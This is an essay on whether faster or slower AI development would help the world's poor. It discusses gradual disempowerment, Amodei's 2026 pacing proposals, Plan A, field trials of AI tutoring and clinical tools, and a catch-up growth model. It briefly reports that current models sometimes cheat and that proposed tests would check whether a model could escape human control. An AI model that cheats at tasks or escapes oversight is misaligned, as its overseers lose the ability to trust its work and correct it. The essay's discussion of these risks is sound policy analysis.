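In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil can stay rich without educating its people or keeping them healthy, because it does not depend on taxes from their work. Economists call this the resource curse, and it is one explanation of why many oil states are badly governed. Drago and Laine fear that income from AI would have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere.

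They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace more senior employees as AI improves. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a girl's education and later collects an extra $15,000 in taxes on her wages. If AI does the work she would have done, the government gets its revenue from the AI's owners, whether or not she went to school. It may still educate her because it cares about her or needs her vote, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

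The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study of many countries over long periods that found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Oman's monarchy neglected its people until the 1970s, when a new sultan facing an armed rebellion spent oil money on schools and hospitals. Good institutions or a credible threat of revolt can therefore make a government share oil income.

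AI could weaken the threat of revolt more than oil did, because it could drive tanks and monitor protesters. Voting might still protect people who do no paid work. Governments in rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners, who earn little from work. But most pensioners once worked, and younger voters expect to become pensioners. Nobody knows whether voters could maintain this spending if almost no one's work were needed.

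Drago and Laine want technical protection against disasters, so that governments have less reason to concentrate control of AI, and they want ordinary people to own and use it. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power. They do not conclude that everyone should stop building AI. Most of their proposals concern the direction of development rather than its speed, although a slower pace would leave more time to carry them out.

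### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues (2025), argues that even the owners of AI could lose control, without any AI seizing power. In its account, the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, ideas spread only if people repeated them, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

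Each step could look sensible. A manager lets AI choose suppliers because her competitors do and it saves money. Later the AI negotiates the contracts, and eventually nobody at the company understands its business well enough to object. Losing human control in one part of society can also make it harder to restore in another. If voters wanted to limit companies run by AI, those companies could pay for lobbying and for media that changed the voters' minds.

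Shareholders could order their AI to serve people better if it was aligned, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would punish those who did. A company that kept people in charge would make slower decisions and lose business to one that did not, just as the careful firm in the payoff table loses to the careless one. This argument is convincing only where competition is intense. A company with a secure lead could tolerate slower decisions, and a government could remove the disadvantage by requiring every firm to keep people in charge.

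Owners would also remain customers, since companies can profit by supplying what people with wealth want. This offers little protection to the poorest half of the world's adults, who own about 2% of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. If their wages disappeared, even a perfectly working market could produce almost nothing for them.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning and historical comparisons, and their forecast has not had a fair test because people still do most of the work. A sustained fall in the share of national income that goes to workers would be useful evidence for it, especially if governments did nothing to replace the lost income.

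### Whether governments would choose better values

If companies choose AI's values badly, governments could build the most advanced AI themselves, but they might choose worse. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese user can switch to another company's chatbot, but it must follow the same political rules.

Democratic governments can also press for dangerous uses. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose because it feared this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later declared the company a supply chain risk. One court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated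 against Anthropic, but in September an appeals court upheld the designation.

In this case a private company refused uses that the state wanted and accepted a commercial loss. It could refuse because the government did not own it. A state monopoly on advanced AI would end the race between domestic companies, but it would also leave no one able to refuse. Laws that apply to every company, enforced by independent courts, could reduce the pressure to be less careful without giving one institution control of the technology.

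## The middle view: spread existing AI and slow the frontier

People who hold the middle view would bring existing AI systems to more schools, clinics and farms while slowing the development of more capable ones. A law that slowed every AI company could still leave people free to use the AI that already exists. Supporters think existing systems could do most of the good that AI can do for the poor over the next few years, so slowing the frontier need not mean giving up the fight against poverty.

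Their argument starts from the gap between how many people AI could help and how many use it. Suppose an AI tutor could help 100 million children but reaches only 5 million. A new model that made the tutor twice as good would double its benefit, while bringing the present version to all 100 million would multiply the benefit by twenty. The advantage of spreading the present version shrinks if the new model is also cheaper to run, since more schools could then afford it.

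The writer Sebastian Mallaby sees a similar gap among businesses. In an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he says he thinks the frontier is advancing extremely fast but companies will need a long time to reorganise themselves around AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They support spreading existing AI but not slowing the frontier, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet.

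### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom named the general principle differential technological development in 2002. It holds that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He reasoned that if research continues, people will eventually invent most of what can be invented, so they have more influence over the order of inventions than over which ones are eventually made.

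For example, suppose that from 2035 terrorists will be able to engineer a deadly virus, and that from 2040 scientists will be able to make a vaccine against any new virus within days. The world would face a dangerous period of five years. Speeding up all research by three years would move this period to 2032–2037 without shortening it. Speeding up only the vaccine research by five years would eliminate it.

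The principle is harder to apply when one technology is both the danger and the protection. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps a bank repair its systems and helps a thief break into them. Its maker can still influence whether the protection comes first, for instance by giving banks the model three months before everyone else.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he wanted people to choose which technologies to accelerate. He called this d/acc, with the *d* standing mainly for "defensive". His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack. Better vaccines would also help the poor, and delivering existing ones doesn't require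 superintelligence.

Buterin also wanted to keep defence decentralised, because he feared that a world authority strong enough to prevent every disaster could become a tyranny. But vaccines and secure software might offer little protection against an AI far more capable than the people defending themselves. In January 2025 he therefore suggested a last resort for use if making people legally liable for harm done with AI was not enough. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. To make this possible, industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless international bodies authorised them every week.

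### A ten-year delay with very fast growth

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has planned a longer slowdown in much more detail. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction.

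In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls a joint system of regulation its "linchpin". According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments track 98.5% of chips through audited data centres. If the other 1.5% were equally powerful, someone who collected all of them would have about one sixty-sixth of those centres' computing power. Developing the inspection technology would take one or two years, and the plan assumes that about ten years will pass before anyone can secretly assemble enough computing power.

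Under Plan A, AI development continues for much of the delay. Models improve rapidly in the early 2030s until they match human geniuses. Developers then pause in the mid-2030s to work on alignment, and afterwards deploy millions of these models. The pause resembles Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" because it comes after AI has reached human level. Plan A therefore relies on AI much more capable than today's, unlike the simplest form of the middle view.

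Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Faster, Please! gives growth of 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% a year through 2037. Growth of 50% followed by five annual doublings would make output 48 times as large.

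A household on $2 a day whose consumption kept pace with growth would reach the $3 poverty line by the end of 2032. At that rate, poor people would lose little income by waiting until 2040 for superintelligence. But most people would no longer earn wages, so they could share in this growth only if they owned some of the machines or governments gave them part of the proceeds.

### How Amodei came to ask for a slower pace

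Amodei moved towards the middle view during 2026. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted only limited rules that burdened companies as little as possible. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, but only if better evidence of imminent danger appeared. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi read the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

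By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had convinced him that frontier AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that independent experts test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that made these dangers worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

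Amodei states the middle view most clearly in the same essay. He wanted stricter rules for AI itself, but for the medicines and other products that AI helps create, he worried more about needless delay. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He suggested that regulators decide now what they would need in order to accept, for example, a computer's prediction of whether a drug is toxic in place of some animal tests.

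In September he asked companies to slow down, and Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
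3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

He committed Anthropic only to the first. He said he had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about preventing later dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes cheat, so he thinks researchers could learn enough from them in an extra year or two to make a serious failure much less likely.

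In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for a law to slow it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI"), the law would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. It would also let regulators block a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

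A 90-day wait would have to apply to four successive models to add one year, and to eight to add two. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The waiting period alone is therefore unlikely to provide the extra year or two soon, and most of that time would have to come from the power to block models.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

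METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is better evidence of an acceleration than Amodei's word alone. By this estimate, the delay is also modest, because even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would achieve as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to in 92.

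### Who agreed and who refused

In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and called for the ability to control the pace. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who missed the chance to sign, argued that fragile institutions need time to adapt and that competition and debt were driving the two leading companies to hurry.

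Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's September essay. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the essay's whole plan. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

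Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's November essay. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods and people's abilities improve. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

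They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were picking from ten equally likely ones. Better models have lower scores. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores and that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. A law is more likely to work, because each company would gain by breaking an agreement that nobody enforced.

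Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, and he cited this as an example. According to Alberto, President Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants China's cooperation on safety but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips.

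The Trump administration has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and several AI companies have signed an accord with Trump in which they promise to police themselves. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and calls for new restrictions are growing, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Trump could still veto a bill that imposed such restrictions.

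### Objections and replies

James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, takes superintelligence seriously but finds the economics of *AI 2040* absurd. He does not believe that an economy could double every year while employment fell to 12% (his figure), partly because the public would rebel long before then. He notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. He suggests that one absurd premise may be enough to discredit the whole scenario.

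His doubts about growth are reasonable, but the plan's method for inspecting data centres could be sound even if its growth forecast is wrong. If AI can't make economies double every year, the poor lose less by waiting for superintelligence than accelerationists claim, but they also gain less during the wait than the AI Futures Project expects.

Accelerationists can also object that funding for the spread of existing models depends partly on developing new ones. Investors fund free chatbots partly because they expect later models to earn far more. Amodei admits that holding models back has led to "costly delays".

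Some AI can spread without this income, because anyone can copy and run a model with open weights (published trained parameters). In July 2026 Pethokoukis judged that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due to be published, was at least roughly as good as the model that had been Anthropic's best until the month before. A health ministry could use such a model for years without funding its maker, though it would still need computers and trained staff. But a long slowdown would also delay the next, better free model.

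The middle view gives up the most in medical research, since existing AI may be unable to find cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's. OpenAI says AI already helps find treatments, but that is far less than the decades of progress Amodei hopes to see in a few years. Faster approval could make up for part of the loss. If approval took six years instead of eight, a drug discovered two years late would reach patients no later than it would have otherwise. Accelerationists can answer that with faster approval and no slowdown, patients would get the drug two years earlier still.

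Other critics suspect that companies asking for a slowdown want to protect their lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier companies would let the established ones write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face costs that its richer rivals could more easily afford.

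Anthropic's own delay is some evidence against this suspicion, because the company announced it even though Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A company that cared only about its lead would have waited for a law that also slowed Google. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Zvi wants much stronger measures, and he adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

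Le Pogam also complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. The concern is serious because an official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company that criticises the government. In June, Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and for the power to be limited to four named risks. Congress could also give the law an expiry date, as MacAskill recommends for major new laws.

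## Whether faster AI would reach the poor

Both the case for speed and the middle view assume that AI's benefits would reach poor people. Economic growth has already benefited a great many poor people. Roughly 1.5 billion fewer people live in extreme poverty than in 1990, although the world's population has grown by more than half.

But the growth that helped them happened mostly in their own countries. Between 2016 and 2024, output per person fell by 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa and by 1.2% in Nigeria, even though it rose by 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States, according to World Bank figures that Latham-Proença (2026) cites in *Catch-up growth after AI*.

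### How long earlier technologies took

The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but about 600 million Africans still have no electricity. Vaccines also spread slowly at first. American children began to receive a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in the 1940s, but in 1974 routine vaccines reached only about 5% of infants in poor countries. That year the World Health Organization started a programme to vaccinate children everywhere, and by 1990 about three-quarters of the world's infants were getting the full course of the combined vaccine. Coverage rose mainly because governments and donors paid for refrigerators, transport and nurses, rather than because research had sped up.

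Mobile phones spread much faster, because companies could put up masts and sell airtime in tiny amounts to poor people. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Latham-Proença infers from their estimates that slow-adopting countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. But non-Western countries on average use a technology only 47% as intensively as Western ones, and this gap has widened over two centuries even as new technologies arrived sooner. The smartphone took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, according to Coefficient Giving.

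A chatbot can spread as fast as the phones it runs on, while a robot or an automated factory needs reliable power, spare parts and engineers. Even chatbots have spread unevenly so far. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". Six months earlier the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, so the gap had grown slightly. An International Monetary Fund analysis of activity on Windows computers, which Coefficient Giving cites, also found that people in poorer countries use language models less. The analysis probably misses some users, since many people in poor countries go online only by phone. Usage figures also overstate the benefit. For example, the essay's author has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, but partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency.

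### What happened when researchers tested it

Randomised trials are better evidence of what AI does for people once they have it. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the Nigerian tutoring programme that Hospodářské noviny praised. The researchers invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools in Benin City to practise English after school, and chose among the volunteers by lottery. The winners, who were about 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in June and July 2024. They sat in pairs at a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task.

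Pupils who won a place went on to score 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.24 higher on the English questions alone. A gain of 0.31 would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The winners also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year. The researchers compared the gains to a year and a half or more of ordinary schooling, and Hospodářské noviny repeated the comparison. It sounds dramatic partly because pupils in these schools learn very little in an ordinary year.

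It is hard to know how much of the gain came from AI. The pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial compares up to 18 hours of supervised study with an AI tutor to no extra study. A teacher with a textbook might have produced some of the same gain. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, and leaving out the largest school halves the estimated effect to 0.16. The researchers corrected for the missing pupils in two ways and still found a benefit, so the programme probably helped.

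Pupils from better-off homes and those with higher marks gained more than the rest. The programme gave some of the poorest pupils one of their first chances to use a computer. All nine schools already had computer labs, and even they often lost power or internet access. The trial therefore does not show how well the programme would work in a village school without electricity.

A Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser had more troubling results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 entrepreneurs for five months. Half could ask an assistant for advice on WhatsApp, and the other half received training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School. The GPT-4 assistant had no measurable effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did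 nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better, Otis and colleagues found.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. For example, an adviser might suggest that a struggling café cut its prices, advertise more and find a cheaper supplier. An owner who knows her costs might skip the price cut, while one who does not might start with it and lose money on every meal. If this explanation is right, an AI that gives everyone the same list of reasonable ideas will most help people who already have good judgment.

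The largest studies are in health care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during each visit and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed the notes found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians with the tool. But when Penda telephoned the patients, 3.8% of those treated with AI help and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which made the model.

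In a later, more rigorous trial at the same chain, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a nearly identical tool. They enrolled 9,691 of the clinicians' patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no benefit, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

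The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans and cost about four US cents per patient. Even a small benefit would be well worth that price, but a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

All these results come from old models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Studies published in 2026 also tested older models. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, among others, on questions from Rwandan health workers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and o3 on Kenyan cases. Both studies compared written answers and did not follow patients. Accelerationists can fairly say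 that today's models might have done better in the trials.

But several of the problems had little to do with the models' intelligence. In the Kenyan clinical trial, experts reviewed 1,000 serious warnings from the tool and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed it only 20% of the time. Korom and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, conclude that the main obstacle in medical AI is now putting models to use rather than improving their quality. The trials are therefore much better evidence for spreading AI than for developing more advanced models faster. None of them compared a newer model with an older one on poor people's health, marks or income.

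### Why a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

A few cents' worth of advice can reach a clinic quickly, but transforming a whole economy takes much longer. According to Coefficient Giving, output per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is now about 25 times as high, even though Mali eventually got trains, antibiotics and telephones. Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants for the organisation and built the model behind its essay, expects something similar if AI makes the leading economies grow much faster.

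He expects poor countries to be late to adopt AI in the work that produces most of their income, partly because cheap labour makes machines a poor investment. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Borrowing is also more expensive in poor countries, and a robot is less useful where the power often fails.

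The model turns these obstacles into a number of years. If the cost of machines halves every *h* years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is *R* times less favourable in the poor country, the lag is

D = h × log₂(R)

If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would become cheaper than the worker in Lilongwe about 15 years after it became cheaper than the one in Seattle. The gap in labor cost per unit of output is usually smaller than the gap in wages, because a worker in a poor country often has worse equipment and produces less. With a tenfold gap and the same three-year halving time, the lag is about ten years, which is Latham-Proença's central assumption.

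Let *b*(*t*) be the extra growth that AI gives the leading economies in year *t*. Poor countries get the same boost *D* years later. Now compare a poor country's income if it adopts AI late, *y_D*, with what its income would have been if it had adopted AI immediately, *y₀*:

ln(y₀ / y_D) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t

The right-hand side is the sum of the boost over the past *D* years, which is the growth the late adopter has not yet received. While the boost is rising, each new year adds more to the sum than the oldest year removes when it drops out, so the gap widens. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows, although they are still 30 seconds apart.

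In the central scenario, machines gradually take over all work in the leading economies within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. The boost then stays at 16 percentage points, so a country ten years behind ends up with an income lower by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 4.95. After 25 years, people in developing countries other than China would have about a fifth of the income they would have had with immediate adoption.

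This result depends heavily on full automation. If machines take over only half of the work people now do, growth reaches 7.7%, and a ten-year lag leaves a gap of about 1.8 times instead of five. Latham-Proença calls the central figure "too fragile for a literal bet". The model also leaves out trade and migration, and its assumption that late adopters eventually get the whole boost may be too optimistic, since some countries have stayed behind on electricity for more than a century.

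### What the model implies for speed

The gap can make the outcome sound worse for the poor than it is. The table shows figures calculated from the model's central settings. Average income in these countries starts at $4,200 a year. The last column shows how long a household on $2 per person a day would take to reach $3 if its consumption grew as fast as the average.

| When the AI boost arrives | Average income after 25 years | Time for the household to reach $3 a day |
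|---|---|---|
| Never | $7,800 | 16 years |
| Ten years late | $22,000 | 15 years |
| Immediately | $108,000 | 8 years |

After 25 years, late AI still makes the average person nearly three times as rich as they would be without AI. But it brings the household across the poverty line only about a year and a half earlier, because the boost starts in year ten and is small at first. People just below the line may escape poverty through ordinary growth before AI does much for their country. The poorest people and those in stagnant economies would have more to gain, if the boost reached them at all.

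In the model, bringing AI forward by a year helps a poor country exactly as much as shortening its lag by a year. Either change raises its income after 25 years by about 17%. Using a formula that converts extra income into lives saved, Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at 115 million lives. An accelerationist could claim the same value for building AI a year sooner. But if haste makes a catastrophe more likely, building AI sooner puts everyone at risk, while shortening the lag mostly requires power lines, loans and trained staff. Latham-Proença himself ranks preventing AI catastrophes above catch-up growth.

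Speed might also shorten the lag. If machine costs halved every two years instead of three, a country with a tenfold disadvantage would be less than seven years behind. This is the best argument for acceleration in the model, but it holds only to the extent that cost is the obstacle, and a faster boom could raise some costs. Investors would want to put their money where growth was fastest, so interest rates in poor countries could rise and make machines harder to afford.

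Faster AI development helps much less where people are still waiting for electricity, as at many rural African schools. Poor countries are probably waiting both for better AI and for basics such as electricity, so developing advanced AI a year sooner would bring its benefits to the poor less than a year sooner.

### Whether cheap labour will still help countries grow

AI might also close the route many countries took to become richer. South Korea, China and Bangladesh all began by using cheap labour to make simple goods for export. Factories brought in foreign money, which paid for better machines, and workers learned skills they could use in more advanced industries.

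In October 2026 the Oxford economist Ian Goldin argued in *From AI boom to economic bust*, published in The Korea Times, that AI is destroying the repetitive jobs at the bottom of this ladder. Robots are replacing factory workers, and chatbots threaten call centres, which employ more than 17 million people worldwide. Africa, he writes, needs 21 million new jobs a year just to keep up with population growth. He rejects the World Bank's hope that poor countries can use AI to skip stages of development, as they skipped landlines by adopting mobile phones. Unlike mobile phones, which gave poor people a service they had lacked, robots can take away their chance of factory work.

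Low wages protect these jobs for a while, since a clothing factory in Addis Ababa has little reason to buy expensive robots. But it could still lose its foreign customers once a factory in Ohio or Guangdong can use robots to make the same shirt for less.

Some of this work has so far proved surprisingly hard to automate. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in 2016 and 2017, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia. Office work may be at greater risk in the near future, because AI has advanced further at language than at handling cloth. If AI automated only mental work, countries with many young workers could benefit by specialising in physical goods, as Coefficient Giving concedes. But the forecasts of explosive growth assume that robots will learn to do almost everything, and in that case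 those countries would lose their advantage.

Accelerationists therefore can't easily count on both explosive growth and the old route out of poverty, because industrialising through cheap labour takes decades. If automation came later, a country just beginning to industrialise would have more time to sell its goods and train its workers, but it would also wait longer for cheap machines and new medicines. Whether delay helped would depend on how many factory jobs the country could expect to create, which may be few if it has attracted few factories in the past thirty years.

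Goldin's growth forecast seems too confident. He says AI could raise output in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the British and American economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. This assumes AI will do little for construction, care and hospitality. He may be right about today's systems, but the dispute is about later systems that could also do physical work.

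### What ending poverty would cost without AI

Some people think poverty persists mainly because of how the world distributes what it already produces. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of doing so by giving people money. It uses household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's extremely poor people live, and an older poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices.

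Officials don't know exactly how much each household consumes, so Sahoo and colleagues used machine learning to set payments based on things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. Some money then goes to people who don't need it, and others need larger payments because officials can't tell how poor they are. Reducing the poverty rate in these countries from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year, 5.5 times what it would cost with perfect information.

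Extending this to the whole world gives a cost of $318 billion a year, or about 0.3% of world output. At the newer $3.00 line, the cost in the 23 countries is 1.6 times as high. If the same were true everywhere, the total would be about $510 billion a year. Goldin puts current spending on building AI at $2.4 trillion, which would pay the $318 billion annual cost for more than seven years.

One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, a charity that has given cash to about two million people, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. He has an obvious interest in the idea, but also unusual experience of carrying it out. The estimate is good evidence that the world could afford to end most extreme poverty now, but weaker evidence that it could do so in practice. The money would have to be new, and so large a flow could push up prices or exchange rates in poor countries.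 The payments would have to continue every year until people's own incomes rose.

Governments can obstruct both growth and aid, and better advice from AI will not necessarily change this. In 2022 Nigeria spent about $10 billion keeping petrol cheap. Economists had warned for years that the policy mostly benefited better-off people, so an AI adviser would have told ministers nothing new. Successive governments kept the subsidy because they feared that removing it would set off protests, as it had in 2012.

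AI can still help with distribution, and some of the methods already exist. During the pandemic in 2020, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people and sent them cash through their phones.

### Whether abundance would make sharing easier

Accelerationists can reply that the rich would share more if they had more. If world output grew fivefold and the poverty line stayed the same, $318 billion would fall from 0.3% of output to about 0.06%. Voters who refuse to give up a holiday to help strangers might agree to give up a small part of a large pay rise. If AI also made food and medicine cheaper, each dollar would buy more.

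History supports this reply better within countries than between them. As European countries grew richer in the twentieth century, they spent a much larger share of their income on pensions, health care and the unemployed. Foreign aid also grew, but more slowly than the income of the countries giving it. Donor countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in the early 1960s and about 0.33% in 2024, although they had become several times richer.

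Most of the gains from AI would probably go first to a few countries. An unemployed person in Ohio could vote for a share of an American AI company's profits, but a farmer in Malawi could not. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that even in the United States, governments might have less reason to share the gains if they no longer needed people's work. Goldin says governments already have too much debt to compensate people who lose their jobs. The debt would matter much less if AI produced very fast growth, since tax revenue would rise too.

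One way to improve the farmer's chances is to agree on sharing before anyone knows who will become rich. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such a promise costs little while these profits are unlikely, but it becomes harder to keep as they become more likely. OpenAI made a similar promise when it limited its investors' returns, but it removed the limit in 2025, before it had any such profits to share.

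## Nuclear weapons: what was tried after 1945 and what was undone

People who doubt that anyone could withdraw AI once it is in use often point to nuclear weapons, which governments have tried to control for more than eighty years. Some scientists who built the first atomic bombs began arguing for control before anyone had used one.

### The warnings of 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was almost ready to test one. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics. The committee expected that, without effective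 international control, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned of the bomb.

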